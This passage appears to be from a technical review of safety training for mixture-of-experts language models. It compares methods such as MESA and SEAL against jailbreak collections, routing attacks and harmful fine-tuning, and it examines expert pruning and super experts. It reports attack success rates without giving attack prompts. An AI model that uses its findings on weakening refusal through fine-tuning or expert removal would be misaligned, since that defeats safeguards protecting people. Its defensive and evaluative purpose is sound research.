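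MESA selects experts using optimal transport, a method for moving one distribution to another at the lowest total cost. It adds a penalty for departing from the original pattern of expert use, so it doesn't simply choose the lowest-cost experts. Before rescaling, an expert's score is its original frequency multiplied by exp(−C/ε), where C is the expert's cost and ε sets the strength of the penalty. MESA trains the highest-scoring experts together with the routers. On safety data, the routers learn to follow a new distribution that favours low-cost experts, while on general data they learn to keep the original one.

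All the methods below used the same training set of 30,000 examples, half about safety and half about general helpfulness. The table gives the share of safe responses on WildJailbreak and Strata, which are collections of jailbreaks. HumanEval is a programming test.

| Model and method | WildJailbreak | Strata | GSM8K | HumanEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, original | 43.4% | 70.5% | 56.0% | 42.1% | 54.1% |
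| Full fine-tuning | 77.7% | 92.0% | 16.2% | 31.1% | 53.7% |
| *SAFEx* variant | 64.0% | 81.0% | 63.5% | 36.0% | 54.3% |
| MESA | 90.9% | 95.0% | 66.1% | 42.1% | 53.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, original | 75.3% | 88.0% | 96.7% | 92.1% | 80.2% |
| Full fine-tuning | 95.0% | 88.5% | 65.6% | 89.0% | 78.0% |
| *SAFEx* variant | 96.4% | 91.0% | 96.1% | 92.7% | 78.4% |
| MESA | 97.7% | 99.0% | 96.4% | 94.5% | 79.3% |

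MESA has the best safety scores in this table on both models and keeps most of their general ability. But on Qwen3-30B-A3B, accuracy fell from 75.6% to 69.4% on another programming test and from 54.0% to 49.5% on difficult science questions. The *SAFEx* variant lost more accuracy on both.

Full fine-tuning of DeepSeek-V2-Lite lowered its MMLU score by less than half a point but removed most of its ability to solve school mathematics problems, so testing only on MMLU would have missed the worst damage.

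Small differences between these methods may not be meaningful. The introduction to *MESA* gives 90.9% as the Strata score on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, but the results table lists that figure under WildJailbreak. In a later experiment with the same α, the WildJailbreak score was 96.9%.

Choosing experts carefully wasn't enough to protect general ability. Sun and colleagues also trained parts of the method separately:

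| Weights trained | DeepSeek-V2-Lite: WildJailbreak | GSM8K | Qwen3-30B-A3B: WildJailbreak | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 56% | 75% | 97% |
| Routers only | 60% | 53% | 84% | 82% |
| All experts | 83% | 8% | 88% | 31% |
| Chosen experts | 76% | 51% | 92% | 37% |
| Chosen experts and routers | 83% | 61% | 92% | 49% |
| MESA, with routing targets | 91% | 66% | 98% | 96% |

On Qwen3-30B-A3B, training only the chosen experts still reduced the mathematics score by 60 points. Training the routers as well recovered 12 of those points, and adding the routing targets recovered almost all the rest. The targets seem to work like GRIP's constraints during unlearning, by keeping ordinary text routed to its original experts.

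MESA's refusals also held up better than those of the original model or the *SAFEx* variant in most tests that disabled some experts, which is consistent with its aim of spreading refusal more widely. A separate attack on the routing of DeepSeek-V2-Lite succeeded 15% of the time against the *SAFEx* variant but never against MESA or full fine-tuning, so a model can resist this attack without MESA's choice of experts.

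### Where refusal is located

The defensive studies show that both which experts the routers select and what those experts compute can affect refusal. In *MESA*, training the routers alone helped somewhat, but the largest improvements came when training also changed the experts. If the original model doesn't refuse a jailbreak, changing only which experts the routers select probably won't make it refuse reliably.

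It's harder to show that refusal was already located in the experts a method trains. The experiments with random experts in OLMoE suggest that editing can add refusal in many places. Sun and colleagues trained different groups of experts separately and found that the experts most active on safety data improved safety no more than the others, and sometimes less. They suggest that these experts had little room to improve because they had already learned to refuse. If so, the size of an improvement is a poor guide to where refusal was before training.

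The number of experts involved is also uncertain. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, adapters on 15 experts raised the WildJailbreak score by 21 points, so a very small edit can have a large effect. RASA, by contrast, trained many experts in OLMoE. Between 86% and 96% of the experts it selected were in the first four layers, which have 256 experts. Over the whole run it therefore trained at least 200 of those 256, so "the experts of the first four layers" describes the edit almost as well as "safety-critical experts".

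This concentration also weakens one argument that different jailbreaks exploit the same experts. Liang and colleagues found that the sets selected for any two of the three jailbreaks overlapped by 0.31 to 0.38, measured as the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in either. They compare this with 0.07 for sets chosen at random from the whole model. But if each set contained 128 experts drawn at random from the first four layers, the expected overlap would be 0.33. The sets they compared may have been less concentrated than the sets used in training, but the baseline should still take the layers into account.

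Protection also transferred poorly between jailbreaks in some cases. After training with RASA against Persuasion alone, Qwen3-30B-A3B gave harmless responses to 0% of FlipAttack prompts and 6% of DeepInception prompts. If all three jailbreaks relied on the same few faulty experts, repairing those experts should have protected the model better against the other two.

SafeMoE, by contrast, found that the routing of harmful requests in OLMoE shifted most in the upper layers, and that applying the penalty to only the upper half worked about as well as applying it everywhere. These results don't necessarily contradict RASA's, because SafeMoE measures how fine-tuning changes the routing of one request, while RASA compares two differently worded requests. Liang and colleagues also found that when they averaged Δ over many batches, the chosen experts were no longer concentrated in early layers but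 spread almost evenly over all 16. Someone editing the weights who relies on a single batch, or a single way of ranking experts, could easily mistake variation between prompts for the location of refusal.

The practical case for training routed experts is stronger than the case for any particular account of which experts do what. Anyone editing the weights needs to choose experts that run on harmful requests, including disguised ones, and to keep ordinary text going to the same experts as before. Meng and colleagues avoid having to choose by training the shared expert instead.

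## Strengthening refusal through the shared expert

Rewording a harmful request can send it to different routed experts, but the request always passes through the shared expert. Meng and colleagues' method, SEAL, therefore trains only the shared expert and freezes the router and all the routed experts.

The shared expert is also small, and it learns from every token in the training data. In Qwen1.5-MoE, the router selects 4 of 60 routed experts for each token, so with even routing each would learn from only one token in 15. SEAL requires a shared expert, which Qwen3-235B-A22B lacks, according to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*.

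### How SEAL trains the shared expert

SEAL attaches a rank-64 adapter to each of the three projections in every shared expert and trains nothing else. DeepSeekMoE-16B has 27 MoE layers with two shared experts each, so it needs 27 × 2 × 3 = 162 adapters. Each adapter has 64 × (2,048 + 1,408) = 221,184 weights, which gives 35.8 million in total, or 0.22% of the model. The adapters' share ranges from 0.06% in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B to 0.25% in Qwen1.5-MoE. After training, SEAL adds the adapters into the original matrices, so the model runs no slower.

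The training data is PKU-SafeRLHF, a public collection from which Meng and colleagues use 41,251 pairs of answers. In each pair, human annotators preferred one answer to the other on safety grounds. SEAL trains on the pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which has the loss

L_DPO = −log σ( β · [ log(π(safe)/π₀(safe)) − log(π(unsafe)/π₀(unsafe)) ] )

Here π is the probability that the model being trained gives to an answer, π₀ is the original model's probability, σ is the sigmoid function and β is 0.1. At the start the two models are the same, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training multiplies the safe answer's probability by e¹⁰ and divides the unsafe answer's by e¹⁰, the bracket is 20 and the loss falls to 0.13. For a safe answer of 100 tokens, an e¹⁰ increase makes each token only about 10% more probable.

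The loss flattens as the gap widens, so training changes the model little once the gap clearly favors the safe answer. Gradient ascent, which did so much damage in unlearning, has no such limit. DPO normally needs a second copy of the model to compute π₀, but SEAL can recover the original model by switching the adapters off.

### What SEAL++ adds

Training for refusal could overwrite features that the original model already uses to refuse. A second version, SEAL++, treats about 1 to 3% of the features in each shared expert as protected and adds a penalty for changing the weights attached to them:

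L_SEAL++ = L_DPO + 0.1 · average of |BA·P|²

BA is the adapter's update. P is a diagonal matrix with 1 for each protected feature and 0 for the rest, so BA·P keeps only the columns that belong to protected features. In a down-projection, each column determines what one feature writes to the residual stream. If an expert had four features and the second were protected, training could change the other three columns freely, but changing the second would incur a penalty. The penalty discourages changes to protected columns but still allows them, so it is a weaker constraint than null-space projection.

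This explanation works only for the down-projection. In the other two projections, the rows correspond to features and the columns to the numbers in the residual stream. The paper's list of symbols also describes the protected part differently, as 32 directions in the stream. Anyone reproducing SEAL++ should check which version the code uses.

### Results on harmful requests

Meng and colleagues tested both versions on four models, with 720 plain harmful requests and 720 jailbreak prompts. They also measured compliance after further fine-tuning on 300 harmful examples. They used OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to judge the responses. The table gives attack success rates.

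| Model and test | Original | SEAL | SEAL++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMoE-16B, plain requests | 61.3% | 8.5% | 9.9% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.1% | 46.8% | 46.7% |
| After harmful fine-tuning | 94.1% | 86.5% | 87.5% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE, plain requests | 27.5% | 15.6% | 13.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 66.4% | 57.5% | 56.5% |
| After harmful fine-tuning | 86.9% | 74.3% | 72.5% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, plain requests | 20.7% | 2.4% | 1.8% |
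| Jailbreaks | 53.6% | 33.8% | 33.2% |
| After harmful fine-tuning | 77.8% | 48.9% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, plain requests | 5.8% | 1.1% | 1.7% |
| Jailbreaks | 31.9% | 24.0% | 22.8% |
| After harmful fine-tuning | 53.2% | 47.1% | 33.8% |

SEAL made every model safer on every test. The largest improvement was on plain requests to DeepSeekMoE, which originally complied with most of them and so had the most room to improve. On Qwen3.5, harmful answers fell from 5.8% to 1.1%, or from about 42 to 8.

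Jailbreaks still worked on SEAL's models 24% to 58% of the time. RASA stopped nearly all jailbreaks, but its tests used the same kinds of jailbreak as its training, while SEAL's training data and jailbreak prompts come from separate collections. The models also remained easy to misuse after harmful fine-tuning, so SEAL gives an open-weight model only limited protection against someone determined to retrain it.

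SEAL++ did better than SEAL in 8 of the 12 comparisons, mostly by about a point or less. After harmful fine-tuning, it was 13 points better on Qwen3.5 but 10 points worse on GLM. In a small test with automatically optimised prompts, attack success stayed at 8% for SEAL and rose from 6% to 14% for SEAL++, but that rise is only four of 50 answers. Varying the penalty's weight from 0.01 to 10 in shortened runs on Qwen1.5-MoE had almost no effect on safety or MMLU. The preference training therefore seems to produce most of the improvement in safety, and Meng and colleagues reach the same conclusion for tests that change only the prompt.

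The judge classified every response twice and gave the same label 98.1% of the time, but both labels could still be wrong. The attack success rate counts unclear answers as safe, so a model that began to ramble would look safer.

*SafeStart* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026), a study of how faster serving affects refusal, used a different judge and different requests. In that study, the original Qwen1.5-MoE complied with 7.6% of plain harmful requests, compared with 27.5% in the SEAL study. Two people also labeled 587 responses for *SafeStart*. In one comparison, harmful compliance changed by 18.4 points according to the automated judge and by 13.6 points according to the human labels, counting only clearly harmful answers. The differences between the original models and SEAL are therefore more informative than the rates, but even those differences may depend on the judge.

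### Shared experts compared with routed experts

To compare routed experts with the shared expert, Meng and colleagues repeated the training on Qwen1.5-MoE using the routed experts they ranked as most relevant to safety. Training three of these per layer involved roughly as many weights as training the shared expert, and training ten involved four to five times as many. The shared-expert rows use the SEAL++ settings.

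| Weights trained | Plain requests | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5% | 66.4% |
| 3 routed experts per layer | 22.2% | 66.0% |
| 10 routed experts per layer | 18.8% | 63.7% |
| Shared expert | 13.1% | 56.5% |
| Shared expert and 3 routed | 8.2% | 61.8% |
| Shared expert and 10 routed | 8.9% | 62.8% |

Training the shared expert protected the model better than training ten routed experts per layer, and it involved far fewer weights. The result was similar with KTO, which learns from single answers labelled good or bad instead of pairs of answers. Attack success on plain requests was 11.7% after training the shared expert and 24.6% after training a similar number of weights in routed experts.

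However, part of the shared expert's advantage may come from faster learning. All runs used the same training settings, and the gap between safe and unsafe answers grew to 5.3 with the shared expert but only 3.3 with three routed experts. A routed expert processes fewer tokens, and its gate weight scales down its training signal. With more steps or a higher learning rate, the routed experts might have performed as well.

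There is also some theoretical support for the idea that shared experts learn faster. *On DeepSeekMoE* (2025) analyses simple linear experts and finds that the data needed to estimate a shared expert to within an error ε grows as ε⁻⁴, compared with ε⁻¹² for routed experts in one difficult case. At these rates, halving the error would take 16 times as much data for the shared expert and 4,096 times as much for the routed ones. The analysis covers learning an expert from data, which is quite different from adjusting one in a trained language model.

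Training both shared and routed experts gave the best result on plain requests but did worse on jailbreaks than training the shared expert alone. The paper's summary highlights an attack success rate of 4.8% when SEAL is combined with a "router-level" defence, more than five times lower than with that defence alone. But the researchers got this figure by training the shared expert and three routed experts per layer with the router frozen, and they measured it on plain requests after disabling parts of the model. Meng and colleagues leave combining SEAL with methods that do protect the router, such as SafeMoE, for future work.

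### The cost in general ability

In the main results, SEAL lowered the average over five capability benchmarks by 0.4 to 0.7 points. The largest fall was 1.4 points, for SEAL++ on GLM. The separate benchmarks show more variation. This table gives the change in points after SEAL:

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | TruthfulQA | PopQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.1 | +1.8 | −2.8 | −0.6 |
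| DeepSeekMoE-16B | −1.1 | +0.5 | −0.6 | +7.1 | +0.1 | +1.2 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | +2.6 | +0.2 | −1.3 | +6.2 | +1.4 | +1.8 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | −1.5 | −0.2 | +0.1 | +8.4 | −2.8 | +0.8 |

The averages in this table rise for three of the models, but in the main results they fall for all four. The starting scores also differ. The original GLM, for example, averages 58.5% in one set of results and 61.5% in the other.

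Most of the rise comes from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Training on human preferences may improve this score directly, so it is a poor measure of whether older abilities survived. Without TruthfulQA, the average changes are −1.2, −0.3, +0.7 and −1.1 points, in the order of the table. The clearest losses are on PopQA, a test of factual recall, where both Qwen models fell by 2.8 points. With 2,000 questions, each score has a standard error of about one point, so these losses are probably real. SEAL++ lost up to 4.0 points on PopQA and 2.5 on GSM8K.

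This damage is small compared with that from full fine-tuning in the MESA experiments. It's less clear that SEAL does so little damage because it edits the shared expert, since preference training may do little damage whichever weights it changes. Sun and colleagues also tested an existing safety method with and without a preference stage. On DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the GSM8K score fell from 56% to 16.4% with supervised training alone and to 15.5% when preference training was added, so nearly all the damage came from supervised training.

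*ShallowDefend* (2026) gives similar evidence from Llama-3.1-8B, a dense model. Average performance on ordinary tasks was 66.3% before safety training, 66.4% after training with DPO, and 65.0% after supervised training. To separate the effect of the loss from that of the location, someone would need to train attention adapters on SEAL's data with SEAL's loss and compare them with SEAL at the same number of trainable weights.

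### Whether an edit that reaches every token harms every token

The shared expert processes every token, so changing it can strengthen refusal across many inputs, but a bad change can also damage the model broadly. *DeepSeekMoE* (2024), which introduced DeepSeek's shared experts, shows how much a model can depend on them. The researchers disabled the shared expert in a model with 2 billion parameters and ran one more routed expert in its place. The model's loss on ordinary text rose from 1.808 to 2.414, worse than the 2.060 of a dense model with a tenth of the parameters.

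Training an adapter on the shared expert should do much less damage than removing the expert, because the adapter only adjusts it. However, the damage depends heavily on the training objective. Gradient ascent on shared experts did serious damage in *SEUF*'s tests, but SEAL's results show that the shared expert can tolerate a gentler objective.

The edit may also act on many more tokens than refusal requires. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues traced most of the refusal changes they studied to the prompt and the first few tokens of the answer. A shared-expert edit keeps acting through the rest of a long answer, where it may affect the text without making the model safer. Most answers in SEAL's benchmarks are short, apart from the worked solutions in GSM8K, so it would be useful to test the edited model on writing long documents or programs.

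The most important omission in the SEAL evaluation is a test of how often the trained models refuse harmless requests, since refusal training in the shared expert also affects harmless prompts. General benchmarks can't replace such a test. In *ShallowDefend*'s experiments, for example, a method called X-Boundary left ordinary task performance almost unchanged but raised refusals on one set of harmless requests from 30.0% to 50.3%. DPO raised them only to 34.4%, which is encouraging for SEAL, but that result comes from a dense model and different training data.

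### How independent of the router the edit is

The shared expert runs regardless of which experts the router selects, but this doesn't make refusal independent of the router. Like other edits, training the shared expert can cause routing shift in later layers, even when every router is frozen.

Training did change the internal vectors considerably in two of the models. Meng and colleagues compared the vectors before and after training using a similarity score, where 1 means the same structure. The score was 0.97 for Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeekMoE, but 0.76 to 0.78 for Qwen3.5 and as low as 0.38 for GLM. Measuring routing stability on ordinary text would show how much these changes affected which experts were selected.

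The strength of the edit can also vary from token to token in two of the models, Qwen1.5-MoE and Qwen3.5, because they have a gate on the shared expert. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues point out that DeepSeekMoE-16B always adds the shared expert's output at full strength. The formula in the SEAL paper leaves out the gate.

Meng and colleagues also counted safety-related features and found them less dense in shared experts than in routed ones. The ratio of shared to routed density was 0.63 in Qwen1.5-MoE, 0.86 in Qwen3.5, 0.88 in DeepSeekMoE and 0.89 in GLM. They argue that shared experts make up for this by running on every token.

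In DeepSeekMoE, each token passes through two shared experts and six routed experts of the same width. If a routed expert has 100 safety-related features, the two shared experts have 176 in total and the six routed experts have 600. Routed experts would then supply more than three-quarters of the safety-related features that run on an average token, so most of the model's original refusal mechanism may still depend on the router.

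The four models rank in the same order by proportional fall in attack success as they do by these ratios, on both plain requests and jailbreaks. On plain requests, the fall was 43% for Qwen1.5-MoE and 81 to 88% for the others. The edit may work better where the shared expert already has more to do with refusal. But the two models with the lowest ratios are the two Qwen models, whose gates can weaken the shared expert's output, and four models aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

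The shared expert does not always preserve refusal when routed experts are damaged. When the researchers disabled parts of the routed experts, SEAL still reduced compliance with plain harmful requests on three of the four models. Qwen3.5, however, complied with 13.2% of them after SEAL and only 5.9% without it. GLM also complied with slightly more jailbreaks with SEAL (62.1%) than without it (58.2%). Meng and colleagues suggest that Qwen3.5's shared expert is too small to compensate for the damage, and that training it may have disturbed the routing that supported refusal. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues found that refusal weakened in two models when fewer routed experts ran, although the shared experts still processed every token.

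SEAL is a preprint from one group at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, and its largest model has 35 billion parameters. No independent replication appears to have been published by November 2026. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues cite SEAL as a defence but don't test it.

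## What removing or damaging experts does to general capability

The number of weights edited is a poor guide to how much an edit damages a model, because the rest of the model depends on some experts far more than on others. SEAL trained adapters equal to at most 0.25% of a model's weights and lowered its capability scores only slightly. But removing three particular experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 0.05% of its weights, destroys its ability to reason. Removing half of its experts, and so almost half of its weights, can leave its programming scores nearly unchanged.

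### Super experts

Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, identified these three experts by looking for extreme values in the outputs of the down-projections. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, one expert in each of layers 1, 2 and 3 produced the largest values, 744, 540 and 430. The next-highest expert reached 63.5, and the tenth-highest 12.1.

An expert counts as a super expert if its largest output exceeds that of 99.5% of the model's experts, is more than a tenth of the largest output from any expert in the model, and occurs in a layer where very large values build up in the residual stream. By this definition, Qwen3-30B-A3B has 3 super experts out of 6,144, Mixtral 8x7B has 1 out of 256, and DeepSeek-R1 has 10 out of more than 15,000.

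The extreme outputs affect attention through a chain of steps:

1. The router gives the super experts very high scores on the first token of a text.
2. Their down-projections write a few enormous numbers into that token's residual stream.
3. These numbers stay in the stream through nearly all the later layers.
4. Attention heads in those layers direct much of their attention to the first token, which researchers call an attention sink.

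Attention weights sum to 1, so a head has to put weight somewhere even when no token in the text is useful. That weight usually goes to the first token, even when its meaning is irrelevant. Removing the three super experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B eliminated the enormous values and reduced attention to the first token by roughly 90% in most layers.

Su and colleagues removed the super experts by skipping them whenever the router selected them. For comparison, they also removed the same number of randomly chosen experts.

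| Model and test | Original | Without super experts | Without random experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, perplexity | 8.70 | 59.86 | 8.71 |
| MMLU | 77.8% | 56.0% | 77.8% |
| GSM8K | 89.6% | 42.4% | 89.8% |
| MATH-500, reasoning mode | 88.0% | 1.4% | 89.0% |
| AIME 2024, reasoning mode | 80.0% | 0% | 80.0% |
| HumanEval, reasoning mode | 43.9% | 0% | 42.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, perplexity | 3.33 | 5.18 | 3.35 |
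| MATH-500 | 97.6% | 4.0% | 98.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 79.3% | 0% | 77.7% |
| LiveCodeBench | 63.4% | 0% | 62.4% |

MATH-500 and AIME test harder mathematics than GSM8K, and LiveCodeBench tests programming. Without its super experts, the model repeated itself until it reached the maximum length on nearly every MATH-500 problem. Removing random experts had almost no effect, even when they came from the same layers as the super experts.

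The measured damage depends heavily on the test. Qwen3-30B-A3B kept more than two-thirds of its MMLU score but almost none of its ability to solve problems that require long reasoning. DeepSeek-R1's perplexity rose by only about 50%, even though the model could no longer solve mathematics problems.

The loss of attention sinks is a plausible reason for the collapse, but removing an expert also removes everything else it computes. Restoring the enormous values in the first token's residual stream, with the super experts still missing, would test this explanation more directly. Removal is a much cruder change than most edits, so these results don't show how much harm a small update to a super expert would do.

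Super experts are easy to miss in a ranking of experts by how much they run. For example, an expert that runs only on the first token of each 2,048-token text, with a gate weight of 0.9, would have an average gate weight of about 0.0004 over all tokens and look almost unused. *What We Keep of What We Forget* (Ali, Bibi and colleagues, 2026) reports such a case in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Removing the half of the experts that ran least often made the model collapse because that half included a super expert. Keeping that expert prevented the collapse.

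### How many experts a model can lose

Research on compression shows the other extreme. Expert pruning removes whole experts to save memory, usually without further training. Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, score each expert by the average size of its weighted output:

S_n = average of g_n · |E_n(u)| over the tokens for which the router selects expert n

REAP removes the lowest-scoring experts in each layer. It scores each expert by the average size of its weighted output, counting only the tokens that reach that expert, so a rarely used expert can still score highly. For example, an expert that runs on 100 tokens with an average output size of 5 scores 50 times as high as one that runs on 10,000 tokens with an average of 0.1, even though the second has the larger total (1,000 compared with 500). A super expert should therefore also score highly.

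The table shows how two models performed after REAP removed a quarter or half of their experts. In SWE-bench Verified, a model works as an agent to fix real software bugs.

| Model and test | Original | 25% removed | 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, programming | 55.8% | 55.1% | 54.1% |
| Mathematics | 88.7% | 88.8% | 85.7% |
| Creative writing | 81.1% | 80.4% | 71.8% |
| Multiple choice | 72.1% | 66.5% | 50.3% |
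| Kimi K2, programming | 63.1% | 64.0% | 62.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.4% | 58.0% | 57.6% |
| Tool use | 66.6% | 63.5% | 56.4% |
| Multiple choice | 78.0% | 77.3% | 64.3% |

The results for Qwen3-30B-A3B come from several pruned models, because Lasby and colleagues chose which experts to prune separately for each test, using programming text for the programming test, mathematics text for the mathematics test and so on. When they used general web text instead, programming scores fell sharply, in some cases to zero. A single pruned model that needs all these abilities will therefore probably lose more than the table shows.

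Which experts are removed also matters a lot. Removing the least-used quarter of Kimi K2's experts reduced its SWE-bench score to zero, while removing the quarter that REAP selected caused no loss. But even with REAP, success in multi-turn tool-use conversations fell from 35.5% to 26.3% when a quarter of the experts were removed, and to 16.4% when half were. A pruned model that does well on one kind of agent task may therefore do poorly on another.

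Other experts can often make up for a missing one, which helps explain why large cuts are possible. *Reconstruction-Optimized Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) notes that an expert's value depends on which others remain, and its method updates the remaining experts to compensate. If two experts do nearly the same work, removing either may do little harm but removing both could do a lot, which tests that disable one expert at a time can't detect.

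### Gate weights after an expert is removed

Someone who removes an expert also has to decide what to do with the gate weights of the others. Suppose a router gives four experts probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and selects the top two. Some models, such as Qwen3-30B-A3B, rescale the selected probabilities to sum to 1, which gives gate weights of 0.57 and 0.43. Others, such as OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, use the probabilities directly, so the gate weights are 0.4 and 0.3.

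An editor who removes the first expert has at least four options. The table gives the new gate weights of the second and third experts.

| Option | Model that rescales | Model that uses probabilities directly |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the removed expert from the router and apply the model's usual rule | 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.50 and 0.33 |
| Leave its place empty | 0.43 and 0 | 0.30 and 0 |
| Leave its place empty and rescale the rest to sum to 1 | 1.00 and 0 | 1.00 and 0 |
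| Select a replacement and use the original probabilities | 0.30 and 0.20 | 0.30 and 0.20 |

*Matching the Training-Time Weight Rule in Inference-Time Expert Deactivation* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2026) argues that the worst way to weight the remaining experts depends on how the model weighted its experts during training. If the weights normally sum to less than 1, rescaling them to sum to 1 makes the experts' output too large relative to the rest of the residual stream. If they normally sum to 1, using the original probabilities makes the output too small. Either error recurs in every MoE layer.

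They disabled the least active half of the experts in each layer and compared the four options on the same sets of experts. These are the perplexities:

| Model | Original | Hide and apply usual rule | Leave empty | Leave empty and rescale | Replace at original probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 10.9 | 233 | 799 | 16,073 | 352 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 9.0 | 45.2 | 17.2 | 258,622 | 16.6 |
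| Granite-3.1-3B | 7.9 | 44.3 | 113 | 74.0 | 10,302 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8.0 | 10.9 | 11.2 | 11.5 | 112 |

The option predicted to be worst was the worst in all four models and in a fifth, a smaller Granite model from IBM. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the same experts ran with the same weights in every file, so rescaling alone raised perplexity from 17 to more than 250,000.

Removing only the three super experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B raised its perplexity to about 60, while disabling half of all its experts raised it to about 11. These figures come from separate studies, but the studies reported similar perplexity for the unmodified model, 8.0 and 8.7, so a rough comparison is reasonable.

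In some models, the way gate weights are handled matters little. *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models* (2026) argues that the error from rescaling is generally small because the replacement expert's weight is usually close to the original's. This is reasonable for a router that normally rescales its weights, and the first three options did give Qwen3-30B-A3B similar perplexities. The argument doesn't apply to DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

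Researchers disagree about the first option, hiding an expert before the softmax, in models that use the probabilities directly. Cheng and colleagues say it follows the training rule. Ali and colleagues object that it makes every remaining probability larger, as when 0.3 becomes 0.5 in the example. In their tests on OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, using the original probabilities instead raised average accuracy by 0.8 to 8.5 points. The perplexities in the table favor the original probabilities for DeepSeek-V2-Lite but not for OLMoE, so an editor should test both options. Using the original probabilities requires keeping the removed experts' rows in the router, and some pruning software deletes those rows.

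Choosing the right rule doesn't restore the abilities that the missing experts provided. When Cheng and colleagues disabled half of OLMoE's experts, its GSM8K score fell from 36.2% to zero under every rule they tested on it.

The rule for handling the remaining experts' routing weights also affects studies that disable experts to find out what they do. If refusal weakens after a researcher disables several experts, some of the change may come from the new scale of the layer's output. Comparing results under two different rules would show how much.

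### Experts trained to be removable

Removing an expert is easier when the developer planned for it. *FlexOlmo* (2025) describes MoE models in which different data owners separately train experts on their own closed datasets. The developer then joins the experts, without training them together, using a router that draws on information about each dataset's subject. Anyone running the model can leave out an expert and the data it learned from without retraining the rest.

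The added experts never train together, so none can come to depend on another in the way that most of Qwen3-30B-A3B depends on its super experts. Removing one should therefore mainly remove the capability it added. Combining a general expert trained on public data with the separately trained ones improved results on 31 tasks by a relative average of 41%. Without the added experts, a score that had risen from 50 to 70.5, for example, would fall back to 50, a loss of 29%.

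That example covers removing all the added experts. When only one is removed, the capability loss depends on what the others have learned. If two datasets overlap heavily, leaving out one expert may reduce capability only slightly, because the other has learned much of the same material. This is convenient for a data owner who wants to withdraw, but it is a problem when the aim is to remove hazardous knowledge, because the other expert may still have it.

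For hazardous knowledge, the developer would have to keep the dangerous material in a separate dataset from the start and make sure the rest of the training data doesn't teach the same things. REX applies a similar idea to a finished model by adding experts and deleting them before release.

### What multiple-choice tests miss

GRIP and TRACE preserved most of the original MMLU score, and SEAL changed its five-benchmark average very little. These scores come mainly from multiple-choice questions and short answers. Multiple-choice scoring often only compares the probabilities the model assigns to the given options, so the model doesn't have to write anything. Writing a solution takes hundreds or thousands of tokens, and an early mistake can make the rest of the solution wrong.

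Ali and colleagues show how large the difference can be. They replaced a quarter of the experts in three models with constant vectors, each equal to the average output of the expert it replaced. The multiple-choice column is an average over nine tests.

| Model | Multiple choice: original | Pruned | GSM8K: original | Pruned using general text | Pruned using GSM8K text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 66.8% | 61.2% | 45.5% | 2.4% | 46.3% |
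| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 67.2% | 65.4% | 37.5% | 24.6% | 37.8% |
| Moonlight | 71.5% | 68.7% | 73.8% | 32.6% | 73.8% |

The pruned models kept at least 92% of their multiple-choice scores, but OLMoE lost nearly all of its ability to solve school mathematics problems. Scores on a test of short programming problems fell even more, from 21% for OLMoE and 52% for Moonlight to at most 1.2% for either model.

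The last column shows that the text used to choose the experts accounted for most of the difference. When GSM8K training problems were used, the same amount of pruning left the mathematics scores intact. The REAP results for Qwen3-30B-A3B show the opposite pattern, in which programming scores changed little while multiple-choice scores fell. Lasby and colleagues had used programming text to choose the experts for both tests, which helps explain the programming scores. It doesn't explain the fall in multiple-choice scores, because switching to general web text raised them only slightly. So neither kind of test is always stricter than the other.

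The retain set in unlearning and the preservation text in fact editing play a similar role to the text used to choose experts for pruning. If an editor uses only encyclopedia articles, the method does little to protect ability in mathematics, code or other languages. MMLU scores may not show the loss, as happened with full fine-tuning in the *MESA* experiments.

Multiple-choice scores can also understate a model's knowledge. After Ali and colleagues removed half of Moonlight's experts, the model answered "A" to 93% of MMLU questions. In a version that replaced each removed expert with a small fitted function, correcting for the bias toward certain letters raised the score from 28.7% to 37.7%.

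The same problem could affect WMDP, the test for hazardous knowledge. Its questions also have four options, so a model that almost always answers "A" will score about 25% regardless of how much hazardous knowledge it retains, if the right answers are spread evenly over the letters. Before treating such a score as evidence of unlearning, an editor should count how often the model gives each letter.

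### Long documents and other languages

In *Prune, Don't Merge*, Rasymas and Kvedaras (2026) tested pruned models on real tasks from Hostinger, the web-hosting company where they work. The tasks ranged from sorting products into categories to writing complete marketing emails in HTML. Each task had 2,000 examples in 17 to 35 languages.

After REAP removed a quarter of its experts, Qwen3-30B-A3B did as well as before on three short tasks and on writing emails, but its success rate on writing descriptions of website names fell by 13 percentage points. With half removed, it kept 99% of its average score on the short tasks but only 70% on the two writing tasks.

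Most of the loss on emails came from broken output, such as layouts that didn't fit a phone screen. Emails that passed basic checks for these faults were almost as good as before. The number of emails that repeated text until they reached the length limit rose from 6 to 102 out of 2,000. Removing super experts also causes endless repetition, but the two failures may have different causes.

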